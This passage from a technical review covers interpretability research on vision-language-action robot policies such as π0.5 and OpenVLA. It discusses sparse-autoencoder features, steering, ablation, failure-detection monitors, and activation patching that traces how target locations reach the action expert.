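where $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $C$ the variance of the activations. The second term deals with the dead entries. The error $e=x-\hat{x}$ is what the active entries failed to rebuild, and $\hat{e}$ is an attempt to rebuild that error from dead entries alone. Without this term, a dead entry would contribute nothing to the loss and so would never receive an update.

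SAEs trained from different random starts had similar leading features in the same episode, which suggests that the features come from the policy rather than from chance in one training run. Swann and colleagues also inspected 120 randomly chosen features and found a recognisable pattern in 95, but many of these patterns were narrow. One DROID feature is most active when the robot grasps chess pieces in a particular office.

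### Episode-specific and general features

Swann and colleagues computed four statistics for each feature to separate narrow features from general ones without inspecting thousands by hand. Episode coverage, $c$, is the share of episodes in which the feature is active at least once. The other three are averages over those episodes. The onset count, $\bar{o}$, is the number of times the feature switches on in an episode. The relative run length, $\bar{\ell}$, is the average duration of one active period divided by the length of the episode. The activation strength, $\bar{a}$, is the highest value the feature reaches.

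Swann and colleagues expect general features to come on in short bursts across many episodes, and memorised ones to stay on for long stretches of a few episodes. In a 200-step episode, for example, a feature that is active for ten steps when the gripper closes and ten when it opens has two onsets and a relative run length of 0.05. A feature that responds to the room might stay active for 180 steps, giving one onset and a relative run length of 0.9.

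They labelled 30 LIBERO features by hand, half general and half memorised, and fitted a logistic regression to them:

$$P(\text{general})=\sigma(-4.20+1.89\,\bar{o}+1.80\,c+0.52\,\bar{a}-0.36\,\bar{\ell}),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A separate fit for DROID has the coefficients −1.78, 0.74, 2.36, 0.35 and −1.04 in the same order. The table gives the results for all the backbone layers they examined.

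| Model and data | Active features | Classed as general | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 2.62% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 10.81% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO's goal suite | 9,389 | 42 | 0.45% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that most features match memorised sequences from particular demonstrations, and that larger and more varied training data produce more general features. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since reused the four statistics to compare VLAs with policies that also predict future observations.

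The exact percentages deserve little weight. In the LIBERO formula, a feature that switches on once in every episode scores −4.20 + 1.89 + 1.80 = −0.51 before the two smaller terms, which puts it on the memorised side unless its activation is unusually strong. Swann and colleagues point to a feature that is active only in the first 20 steps, in 73% of LIBERO episodes, and seems to represent the arm's starting pose. The classifier gives it a 0.27 probability of being general. A DROID feature that responds to many kinds of lids also counts as memorised, because it comes on once per episode and lids are rare in the data. They therefore expect the classifier to underestimate the number of general features.

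The difference between LIBERO and DROID also depends partly on the formulas, because the table uses a different one for each dataset. A feature with 1.5 onsets, a coverage of 0.5, and an activation strength and run length of 0.1 each has a 39% chance of being general by the LIBERO formula and 61% by the DROID formula. A stricter standard for LIBERO may be reasonable, since its scenes resemble one another and high coverage is easier to reach there. OpenVLA's low figure is also harder to interpret because the appendix lists a checkpoint fine-tuned on the spatial suite, while the activations came from the goal suite.

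The term "memorised" may also overstate what the statistics measure. A feature that is active in only one kitchen may help the policy recognise that kitchen without storing any movement. Averaging over tokens makes such features more likely, because image tokens far outnumber the rest and so the average mostly describes the scene. Testing whether a feature stores a movement requires activating it in a different scene and watching the robot. Swann and colleagues did this with some memorised features. Some pushed the arm in one direction, while others seemed to bring back movements from training.

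### Longer fine-tuning and knowledge insulation

Swann and colleagues also examined π0.5 at several points during fine-tuning on DROID. As training went on, the average coverage of its features fell and their run length rose, as one would expect if the features were becoming more specific. The researchers describe this as the beginning of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier.

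Knowledge insulation is meant to prevent such losses by keeping the action expert's training errors from altering the backbone, which learns to predict action tokens instead. A model trained this way showed the opposite trend in both statistics, but the differences are small. The median probability of a feature being general was 0.206 with knowledge insulation, compared with 0.190 after 10,000 training steps without it and between 0.179 and 0.181 at the three later checkpoints. The paper calls this weak support and recommends a more rigorous test. According to its appendix, the released LIBERO and DROID versions of π0.5 both used knowledge insulation, so the method does not prevent a large majority of features from being classed as memorised.

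### Steering with general features

Four of the general LIBERO features follow the stages of picking up and placing an object. One activates at each grasp and each placement, so it activates twice in a task with one object and four times in a task with two. Another is active while the arm carries the object and strengthens as the object nears the goal. A third activates when the gripper is above the object, and a fourth near the final placement. In DROID, a feature for transitions between stages activated 16 times while the robot moved eight bottles in one episode.

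Swann and colleagues tested two of these features by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to every token from the tenth timestep onwards. With the pre-grasp feature, the arm approached the object in three tasks and hovered above it without picking it up. With the carrying feature, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal, also in three tasks. In one of these tasks, it ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

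The carrying result is more convincing because many kinds of disturbance could stop a gripper from closing and leave the arm hovering, but few would send an empty gripper to the right destination. Both results are demonstrations on a handful of tasks, with no success rates and no comparison with random directions of the same size. Swann and colleagues also report that many features with a clear pattern had little or no predictable effect when used for steering. A later version of the study adds tests on DROID hardware. Grant and colleagues summarise these tests as showing that SAE features influenced π0.5's choice of object when the instruction was empty.

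A separate test compared layers using randomly chosen features at a fixed, high strength. Changes in the first layer of the action expert moved the gripper most, and the effect fell steeply in later layers. Changes in the backbone layers had weaker effects, and those in the last backbone layer had none. This is expected, because the expert uses the keys and values computed inside each backbone layer and the software discards the last layer's final output, so a change to that output can't reach the arm.

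### Accurate reconstructions that break the policy

If an SAE captures everything that matters in an activation, replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction should leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They trained SAEs on individual tokens, without averaging, and inserted the reconstruction at one layer throughout complete LIBERO rollouts. The second column gives the share of activation variance that the reconstruction explains.

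| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Success, original activation | Success, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 0.911 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 0.998 | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 0.963–0.996 | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 0.959–0.997 | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

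OpenVLA failed every time with a reconstruction that explained 99.9% of the variance, while π0.5 tolerated much less accurate ones. Variance explained treats errors of the same size alike, but a policy can be far more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. A few directions with very large values can also dominate the score. This may have happened at OpenVLA's layer 16, where only about 1,000 of the dictionary's 32,768 entries were ever active.

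Jin and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failures to its discrete actions. A small error in an early layer can change which of the 256 bins scores highest, and the mistakes accumulate over the rollout. Because the output layer scores bins as separate tokens, the new bin may be far from the old one, whereas a shift to the neighbouring bin would change the command by less than half a percent of the range. Each token also influences later ones. Most failed rollouts ended with the arm almost motionless. Once the arm stops, the camera image stops changing, so the policy keeps receiving the same input and giving the same command.

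Grant and colleagues likewise found that base OpenVLA never succeeded with an SAE at any layer except the last. OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous numbers, still succeeded in 80% of rollouts with SAEs trained on individual tokens. This supports the explanation, although the two models also differ in other ways.

### Reading an average and writing it back

Grant and colleagues trained some SAEs on individual action tokens and others on the average over the action tokens, then replaced the policy's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions. Even a policy with continuous actions can fail if the SAE was trained on averaged tokens. X-VLA is a 1-billion-parameter model designed to work with different robot bodies.

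| Model | Success, individual tokens | Success, averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |

For π0.5, the averaged reconstructions had an $R^2$ above 0.95. According to Grant and colleagues, the average no longer distinguishes between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Some algebra shows why the high score is no protection. Write the activation of the $i$-th of the 50 action tokens as

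$$x_i=\bar{x}+\delta_i,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average and $\delta_i$ is what sets this token apart. The SAE receives only $\bar{x}$, and $R^2$ measures how well it rebuilds $\bar{x}$. If the software then writes the result into all 50 positions, every $\delta_i$ is gone, even if $R^2$ is exactly 1. Each position stands for a different future action, so the expert loses much of the information that makes the first action differ from the last.

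The models that tolerated averaging are harder to explain. SmolVLA's result may be weak evidence about averaging, because the model depends only weakly on any single expert layer. When Grant and colleagues set a whole expert layer to zero, SmolVLA's average success across the four LIBERO suites fell only from about 67% to 57%. In X-VLA, by contrast, zeroing any one layer reduced success to 0%. X-VLA's average success without any SAE is about 95%, so reconstruction from individual tokens seriously damaged its performance, and averaging appears beneficial only relative to that poor result.

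How researchers write the reconstruction back also matters. Jin and colleagues use a method that preserves whatever the SAE fails to capture. If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ its list of feature values and $z'$ the list after an edit, the new activation is

$$h'=h+W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z'-z).$$

Only the edited features change the activation, so with no edit $h'$ equals $h$. Grant and colleagues report that a residual write-back, which adds to the activation instead of replacing it, removes the collapse caused by averaging in OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T and X-VLA, although GR00T and X-VLA had not collapsed in the table above. They do not list π0.5 among the models it fixed. If their method works like this formula, the recovery is not evidence that the averaged SAE captures what the policy needs, because the information the SAE misses stays in the activation.

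This also explains how Buurmeijer and colleagues could fit accurate probes to averaged activations, and how Swann and colleagues could find meaningful features in them. A linear probe's reading of the average equals the average of its readings of the individual tokens,

$$W^{\top}\bar{x}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}W^{\top}x_i,$$

so a quantity that affects most tokens in the same way, such as the gripper's height, survives averaging. Both groups steer by adding the same vector to every token, which shifts $\bar{x}$ and leaves each $\delta_i$ in place. The danger lies in replacing the tokens with their average. The two groups also averaged over different tokens in the backbone, most of them image patches, whereas the failure in π0.5 came from averaging over action tokens.

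Grant and colleagues also trained another type of SAE to give similar feature values to neighbouring moments. The cosine similarity between neighbouring moments rose from 0.86 to 0.997, so high that the features hardly changed as the task progressed. Rollout success dropped in all five models, although $R^2$ remained at 0.97 or higher in three of them.

### Switching off one feature at a time

Jin and colleagues also wanted to know which features a policy needs. Testing thousands of features in complete rollouts would take too long, so they selected candidates by comparing features with events in the robot's movement. An algorithm approximates the gripper's path with straight segments and marks the points where the segments meet, which tend to fall at moments such as a grasp or a release. It then groups similar points within each task by camera image, robot state and progress through the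 episode, and discards groups that appear in fewer than half of the task's episodes. A feature scores highly if it spikes, switches on or switches off at the remaining events.

This method has an advantage over choosing features by their activation statistics and interpreting them from video, because it identifies events from the movement alone. But it misses events that don't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping from its grasp.

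They then set one feature at a time to zero throughout each rollout and averaged the results over the top five features for OpenVLA or the top three for π0.5. For comparison, they did the same with the features that had the highest average activation and with random features that the other rankings had not selected.

| Policy and layer | No change | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
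|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, timing helped identify features that matter. The event ranking shared only 5% of its top features with the ranking by average activation and caused a much larger drop, nearly all of it due to three features. However, these features don't seem specific to one event. In a further test, zeroing features selected for a target task reduced success on other tasks by almost as much. Jin and colleagues suggest that the features contribute to computations shared by many tasks.

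In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any high-ranking feature stopped the robot from succeeding, whichever ranking had selected it. Part of the reason may be that zeroing a feature removes its direction multiplied by its current value, so removing a strongly active feature changes the activation more than removing a weak one. The random features were less active by construction, because the most active ones had already been excluded. Even so, removing random features had a noticeable effect at layer 5, where only about 150 of the 1,024 features were ever active and 64 were active at a time, so a typical live feature was on more than 40% of the time. Failure under these conditions shows that the expert depends on the removed vector, but it is weak evidence of what the feature represents.

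Grant and colleagues found a similar difference between architectures. They looked for features whose activity differs between tasks with and without a given concept, favouring features that are often active. In much of π0.5's expert and GR00T's action module, removing a feature cut success on a task by half or more for at least 40% of the feature-task pairs. In OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA's expert, the share was below 10% at almost every layer.

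Removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. Grant and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, with several features carrying the same concept. If two dictionary entries both respond to the bowl, removing one still leaves the policy with the other. π0.5 can also get the information from earlier layers, because its expert reads every layer of the backbone and an edit at layer 11 leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The policy may also never have used the feature, or the label may be wrong. A "bowl" feature found by comparing tasks may respond to the place where the bowl usually stands. Grant and colleagues use activation injection, which replaces whole activations, partly because an object and its training position vary together, so no single feature can separate them.

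On a physical robot arm, Jin and colleagues reduced features more gently, because an abrupt change could have made the arm move dangerously. They had fine-tuned π0.5 to approach either red or yellow chips on command. Suppressing selected features in the expert's last layer left the gripper farther from the chips named in the instruction, while suppressing features in earlier layers had noisier effects. They do not consider this reliable control over which colour the robot approaches.

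### Names that hold on new episodes

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, dispute the conclusion that most features are memorised. They argue that this conclusion comes from averaging tokens and from naming features by eye without testing the names on other episodes. They trained SAEs on individual tokens in OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, another model with an action expert. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activation had dimensions, and a penalty on the features' total activation, rather than a fixed limit on how many could be active, kept most of them at zero.

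They fixed their list of concepts in advance. Some concepts describe the present state, such as "bowl grasped", and others the next action, such as "gripper closes" or "arm moves down". They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true almost every time the feature was active (precision) and the feature was active in at least a minimum share of the moments when the concept was true (recall). Suppose a feature is active 200 times, the bowl is in the gripper in 190 of those cases, and the recordings contain 1,900 such cases in total. Its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.1. When this feature is active, the bowl is very likely in the gripper, but when it is inactive, we can infer little about whether the bowl is there.

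Ahmed and colleagues keep a name only if it passes the same test on new episodes, with a precision of at least 0.9. For OpenVLA, these episodes had new starting positions and included a tenth task that was not used to train the SAE. Many names for states and actions passed, but none did when they applied the same rule to individual neurons, raw activation values, random directions or an SAE trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA. In the action experts, raw activation values did match some movement concepts, and the SAE's advantage was largest for states.

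These results show that some features generalise to new episodes, as Swann and colleagues had also found, but not that most do, because the naming rule sets aside every feature that matches no concept on the list. "Arm moves down" also occurs in every task, so it is a relatively easy concept to find in a new one. Swann and colleagues tried a dictionary that kept text tokens separate but still merged each camera's image patches into one vector. They found fewer than ten general features per layer and concluded that the approach needed more data. The share of general features therefore depends heavily on the method, and no comparison has yet changed only the averaging while keeping the test for generality the same.

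Ahmed and colleagues then held named features at a high value during rollouts. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random directions had little effect. In π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Clamping the feature for movement in the positive x direction reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. Gradients indicated that directions from supervised probes also pointed the wrong way. In OpenVLA-OFT, Jeong and colleagues had likewise lowered the gripper by pushing towards "higher". A feature can therefore accurately indicate a movement and still have the opposite effect when a researcher turns it up.

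### Detecting failures from named features

Named features can be useful for monitoring even if steering with them is unreliable. For every named feature, the monitor of Ahmed and colleagues records whether it is active, how much of the time it was active over three recent periods, and how often it has been switching on and off. If $z_t$ is the list of all these numbers at step $t$, the failure score is

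$$s_t=w^{\top}z_t+w_0.$$

They fit the weights $w$ to successful episodes and to the later part of failed ones. The later part begins when the robot drops the object for the last time or falls clearly behind the usual schedule, whichever happens first. The monitor raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for several frames in a row.

Their main baseline uses the same procedure on the full activation, without an SAE. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, and, in brackets, the share of successful episodes that set off a false alarm. The last column shows a combined version of the monitor that they chose in advance.

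| Test | Full activation | Named features | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial suite | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, object suite | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) | 0.93 (9%) |
| OpenVLA, goal suite | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) | 0.97 (2%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) | – |
| LingBot-VLA, ringing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) | – |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) | – |
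| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) | 0.84 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) | 0.70 (13%) |

In most tests, the named features detect failures about as well as the full activation. On the simulated π0.5 tasks, their alarms came a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the baseline. A timer that raises an alarm when an attempt runs unusually long took 49 to 158 steps.

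π0.5 rarely failed on the simulated tasks, so Ahmed and colleagues moved and rotated objects until about 30% of attempts did. A monitor could score well on such a test partly by recognising an unusual scene. The timing of the alarms counts against this as the whole explanation, because a moved object is visible from the first frame.

The LingBot-VLA scores are low partly because the monitors were given only the opening frames of each episode, while most failures to lift the pot happened later. On the physical robot, an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left few frames to learn from. Neither main monitor did reliably better than chance on the physical robot. The combined version detected 8 of 11 failures in the pot-and-lid task, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in, and gave one false alarm.

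Named features are useful mainly because they can indicate what went wrong. Because the score is a weighted sum, Ahmed and colleagues can split its departure from the normal level exactly into contributions of the form $w_j(z_{t,j}-\bar{z}_j)$, where $\bar{z}_j$ is the average in successful episodes. Suppose the gripper closes just short of a bowl. If the "gripper closes next" feature was active but the "gripper near bowl" feature was not, the explanation would be that the policy commanded the gripper to close too early. A language model turns the largest contributions into a short note.

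These notes mostly agree with the record of active features, but they often misidentify the failure. When checked against the simulator, they gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA episodes and a third of π0.5 episodes, about as often as a fixed rule applied to the same record. On the physical robot, they were right in 3 of 8 cases. The most common error there was confusing a lid the robot had never grasped with one it had failed to place, because the features for holding the lid activated briefly even when the hand was empty.

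## How the model works out where to reach

To reach for an apple, a policy has to combine the object's name from the instruction with its location from the camera images. Probes and SAE features can show that a layer contains one of these pieces of information, but not where the network combines them. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses activation patching to trace this step in π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. In all three, a separate action expert connects to every layer of the backbone, which has 18 layers in π0.5 and 36 in the other two. MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot have similar backbones, but MolmoAct2 learned from real demonstrations and MolmoBot from simulated ones.

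### Layout, request and target location

The study describes a picking task with three variables. The layout $V$ assigns a location to each object, $S$ is the requested object, and the target location is

$$G=V(S).$$

If the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right and the instruction asks for the apple, then $G$ is "left".

An activation could carry any of the three. To find out which, the researchers copy it from a donor run into the original run and check where the predicted movement goes. With "o" for the original run and "d" for the donor, the possible destinations are

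$$Y^V=V^{\mathrm d}(S^{\mathrm o}),\qquad Y^S=V^{\mathrm o}(S^{\mathrm d}),\qquad Y^G=V^{\mathrm d}(S^{\mathrm d}).$$

Copying the layout from the donor run sends the arm to the apple's position in the donor scene. Copying the requested object sends the arm to where the donor's requested object sits in the original scene. Copying the target location sends the arm to where it was heading in the donor run.

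If the donor run has the same scene but its instruction names the banana, and the arm moves right after patching, the patch may have carried either "banana" or "right". The researchers use three kinds of donor to tell these apart. In the table, the original run always has the apple on the left and an instruction that names the apple, so "left" means that the patch changes nothing.

| Changed in the donor run | Donor scene | Donor request | If the patch carries the layout | If it carries the requested object | If it carries the target location |
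|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and request | Banana left, apple right | Banana | Right | Right | Left |
| Request only | Apple left, banana right | Banana | Left | Right | Right |
| Layout only | Banana left, apple right | Apple | Right | Left | Right |

Patching any one variable leaves the arm's direction unchanged in exactly one row. The row where both layout and request change is especially useful. The donor run in that row also reaches left, but for a different object, so a patch that carries only the target location should have no effect.

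The researchers photographed 13 pairs of household objects on a DROID setup, each pair in both arrangements, and combined every scene with a request for either object. They measured the effect of a patch by converting the predicted actions into a path $\tau$ of the gripper and computing

$$E=\frac{\langle\tau_{\mathrm{patch}}-\tau_{\mathrm o},\,\tau_{\mathrm{ref}}-\tau_{\mathrm o}\rangle}{\lVert\tau_{\mathrm{ref}}-\tau_{\mathrm o}\rVert^2}.$$

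Here $\tau_{\mathrm o}$ is the path without a patch, and $\tau_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the path when the instruction asks for the other object in the original scene. The expert starts from the same noise in all the runs compared. $E$ is 0 if the patch does not move the path towards the reference and 1 if the patch moves the path all the way there. For example, considering only endpoints, suppose the original path ends 20 centimetres left of centre and the reference path ends 20 centimetres right. If a patch moves the endpoint to 10 centimetres right, it has moved it 30 of the 40 centimetres, so $E$ is 0.75.

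### From the image and the noun to a location

The researchers traced how the location forms by patching one group of tokens at a time inside the backbone and letting all later layers compute from the changed activations. Each result below is an average over 416 patches, from 26 pairs of runs patched in both directions with eight noise samples per direction.

In the early layers, image tokens encode the scene's layout. Replacing them with tokens from a donor scene redirects the arm whenever the two layouts differ. $E$ is close to 1 for the more influential camera, which is the wrist camera in π0.5 and MolmoBot and the outside camera in MolmoAct2.

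The noun in the instruction encodes which object is requested, also in the early layers. When "apple" in the original run is replaced with the noun token from a run that asks for the banana on the left, the arm goes to the banana on the right. The token therefore can't have transferred the other run's target location, which was on the left. The effect fades in deeper layers.

The target location appears later, in the text tokens. When only the layout changes, both runs have the same instruction, yet copying the text tokens from one run to the other redirects the arm. These tokens must therefore have picked up information from the image, and their effects across all three cases match those expected of a target location.

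In MolmoAct2, the researchers also searched for the smallest set of text tokens that preserves most of this effect. At layer 18, four of 79 tokens preserve 89% of it: the noun, the full stop after the task sentence, the "The" that follows, and a "the" in a later phrase about the robot's state. Leaving out any one of the four reduces this to less than 75%, so the location is spread over several tokens, not held in the noun alone. At layers 19 to 21, preserving about three quarters of the effect takes 10 or 11 tokens. By layer 22, much of the effect has moved to a special token at the end of the prompt.

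Language tokens seem to play a similar role in models that have never controlled a robot. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocks attention between chosen tokens in Qwen3-VL-4B. The model's accuracy on one test of spatial relations is 99.5%. Blocking the last token's access to the image does not change this score, but blocking the text tokens' access lowers it by 40.5 points. Robot training may therefore reuse a route that image and text training had already created.

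In π0.5, image tokens also carry the target location. Swapping in middle-layer image tokens from a donor run redirects the arm even when the two runs have identical images and differ only in the instruction. π0.5 lets image tokens attend to the instruction, so they can combine it with information about the scene. In the Molmo models, the image comes before the instruction and image tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the same swap has exactly zero effect.

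### Blocking the routes

Patching shows that an activation can redirect the arm, but the policy may hold the same information elsewhere. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for the routes a policy needs by using attention knockout, which prevents one group of tokens from attending to another. They point out that knockout tests whether a route is necessary, while patching tests whether its content is sufficient. The table shows success rates in percent on LIBERO, with 200 rollouts per suite and the route blocked in every layer.

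| Policy | Blocked route | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | Between image and text tokens | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | From text to action tokens | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | From image to action tokens | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | From text to action tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
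| OpenVLA | From image to action tokens | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

The goal suite is again the most informative, because only the instruction distinguishes its tasks. π0.5 does as well as usual when its action tokens can't attend to the text, so the instruction must reach them through the image tokens. When image and text tokens can't exchange information, success falls to 11.5%, about what a policy would get by ignoring the instruction and doing one of the ten tasks. This fits the finding that π0.5's image tokens come to hold a location that depends on the instruction.

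OpenVLA depends more on the text tokens. Its image tokens also come before the instruction and can't attend to it, so the pattern agrees with what patching showed in the Molmo models. This evidence is weaker, though, because blocking the whole prompt removes much more than a location and puts the network in a state that never occurred in training.

### The layers that the action expert reads

To find where the location passes from the backbone to the action expert, *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* leaves the backbone's computation unchanged and replaces only what the expert receives through selected connections. The table gives the highest $E$ for a single connection and for three neighbouring ones, averaged over the cases where the target location changes.

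| Model | Best single connection | Best three neighbouring connections |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Over 0.50 (layer 24) | Close to 0.70 |
| π0.5 | Over 0.35 | Over 0.70 |
| MolmoAct2 | Nearly 0.30 | Over 0.40 |

Most other connections have little effect on their own. When the layout and the request both change but the target stays on the same side, $E$ never exceeds 0.022 in either direction for any connection or group of three in any model, as expected if the connections carry the target location.

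Another possible explanation is that the expert receives the layout and the requested object separately and works out the location itself. Replacing a connection's entire content would then transfer both, and the result would still be "left". To check this, the researchers looked at the patches of token groups inside the backbone, at the layers the expert reads. If the image tokens still supplied the layout and the noun supplied the object, swapping only one of these groups would send the arm right. But swapping the image tokens, the noun or all the text changed $E$ by at most 0.05, compared with 0.42 to 0.88 when the target location changed. This rules out the layout coming from the image tokens and the object from the noun. The text tokens other than the noun could still hold the layout and the object as separate pieces of information, since swapping all the text would then transfer both.

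The researchers conclude that a band of one to three layers accounts for most of the backbone's influence on the action. This describes MolmoBot and π0.5 better than MolmoAct2, in which patching the best three connections moves the path less than halfway to the reference. Connections outside the band also contribute, because the path still moved noticeably towards the other object when the researchers patched only those.

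### Removing most of the connections

If the expert needs only a few layers, a policy without the other connections should work. The researchers tested this in MolmoBot by keeping only the expert's connections to layers 23 to 25, or to layer 24 alone. They trained some policies this way from the start of robot training and adapted others from the released policy with 50,000 further training steps. They then ran each policy in the same 3,000 simulated episodes, 1,000 for each kind of task. Success rates are in percent.

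| Layers the expert reads | Training | Pick up | Pick up and place | Place next to an object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Released policy | 62.0 | 57.4 | 21.2 | 46.9 |
| 23–25 | From the start | 57.7 | 59.2 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| 24 | From the start | 63.0 | 53.0 | 20.8 | 45.6 |
| 23–25 | Adapted | 56.8 | 55.4 | 23.1 | 45.1 |
| 24 | Adapted | 54.7 | 54.0 | 24.9 | 44.5 |
| 12 | Adapted | 25.7 | 20.9 | 6.9 | 17.8 |

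With 3 of 36 connections, the average is almost unchanged. Success at picking up fell by 4.3 points, and the other two tasks improved slightly. The placing scores count an episode as successful if the object was in the right place at any point. The results are similar when only its final position counts, with 50.7% against 49.6% for placing and 18.0% against 15.1% for placing next to an object.

The smaller policy needs 33% less computation per action chunk. About half of the saving comes from the expert, and the rest from stopping the backbone after layer 25, since nothing uses the output of the later layers. On an H100 processor, the time to produce a chunk fell from 311 to 209 milliseconds.

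These results go beyond the patching experiments, which changed one prediction at the start of an episode, before the arm had moved. The reduced policies, whose layers were chosen from the patching results alone, had to grasp and place objects in a closed loop, in scenes that the patching experiments had not included.

However, the researchers retrained the policies after removing the connections. Retraining could have moved information, such as how to close the gripper, into layers 23 to 25 when the released policy gets it from elsewhere. The results therefore show that a few connections are enough for a policy trained to use them, but not that the released policy ignores the others. Cutting the connections without retraining would test whether it does.

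The layer-12 policy shows that the choice of layer matters, but layer 12 is only one alternative, and an early one. A layer after the band would be a harder test, because the location could still be present there and a retrained expert might use it just as well. Patches in MolmoBot's last layers have almost no effect, but this may only mean that the expert has already read the location by then. Some designers have also chosen a sparse connection without causal analysis. In *Rho* (2026), every layer of the action expert reads the same intermediate layer of the backbone.

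For the test on a real robot, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of π0.5 on DROID, one with all 18 connections and one with only those at layers 14 to 16. They ran each version 100 times in total across seven tabletop tasks. The reduced version succeeded 67 times and the full version 64 times. With so few trials, the reduced version could be anywhere from about 10 percentage points worse to 16 points better. It did worse than the full version at putting a marker in a mug (10 successes out of 20, compared with 15) but better at putting a mug in a bin (8 out of 10, compared with 3).

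The reduced version finished its successful trials faster, in 26.5 seconds compared with 34.9 (the median for each task, averaged over the tasks). Faster computation can't explain this, because removing the connections saves only 5% in π0.5. The researchers suggest that the layers they kept may be less prone to overfitting, but they have not tested this.

### A backbone in which early layers matter more

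The late band may depend on how a model processes images. In π0.5 and the Molmo models, a vision encoder analyses the image before it reaches the first backbone layer. *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes NEO-VLA, which has no such encoder. Its 40-layer backbone receives lightly processed image patches, so its early layers have to do much of the visual processing.

Fan and colleagues compared experts that each read a different set of 28 backbone layers. After training the whole model, an expert reading layers spread over the full depth succeeded in 95.3% of LIBERO rollouts, compared with 92.5% for one reading only the last 28. With the backbone frozen, the rates were 90.9% and 86.7%. The researchers also replaced what one expert layer reads with the matching content from another scene and task. This increased the error in the predicted movement most at layers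 0 to 10, whereas random noise with an effect of the same size hardly mattered.

These swaps did not separate the target location from other differences between two scenes. An early layer could matter because it holds fine visual detail, such as the exact edge of a bowl, even if the model chooses the target later. But the result shows that an engineer can't assume late connections are enough in every architecture.

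Early visual information does not help every model. When Fan and colleagues gave the expert of a Qwen3-VL policy direct access to the middle of its vision encoder, the success rate fell from 79.5% to 64.9% with a frozen backbone and stayed about the same with full training. They argue that NEO-VLA's early layers may be useful because its training shaped them together with language.

### Does the backbone or the expert hold the location?

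Grant and colleagues give a different account, in which the backbone holds the goal and the expert holds the coordinates. When they replace the expert's activations in π0.5 with those from another task, the arm follows the other task's path in the current scene. In SmolVLA, injecting activations into the expert overrides the current task in 78.6% of cases, compared with 25.6% for the backbone. Injecting into the expert makes the arm reach for the wrong place, while injecting into the backbone makes it stall.

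Probes partly support a division of labor between the backbone and the expert. In SmolVLA, they recover the simulator's true state much better from the expert than from the backbone. In π0.5, they identify the goal in 76.4% of cases from the backbone and 62.6% from the expert. No single model clearly shows both halves of the division.

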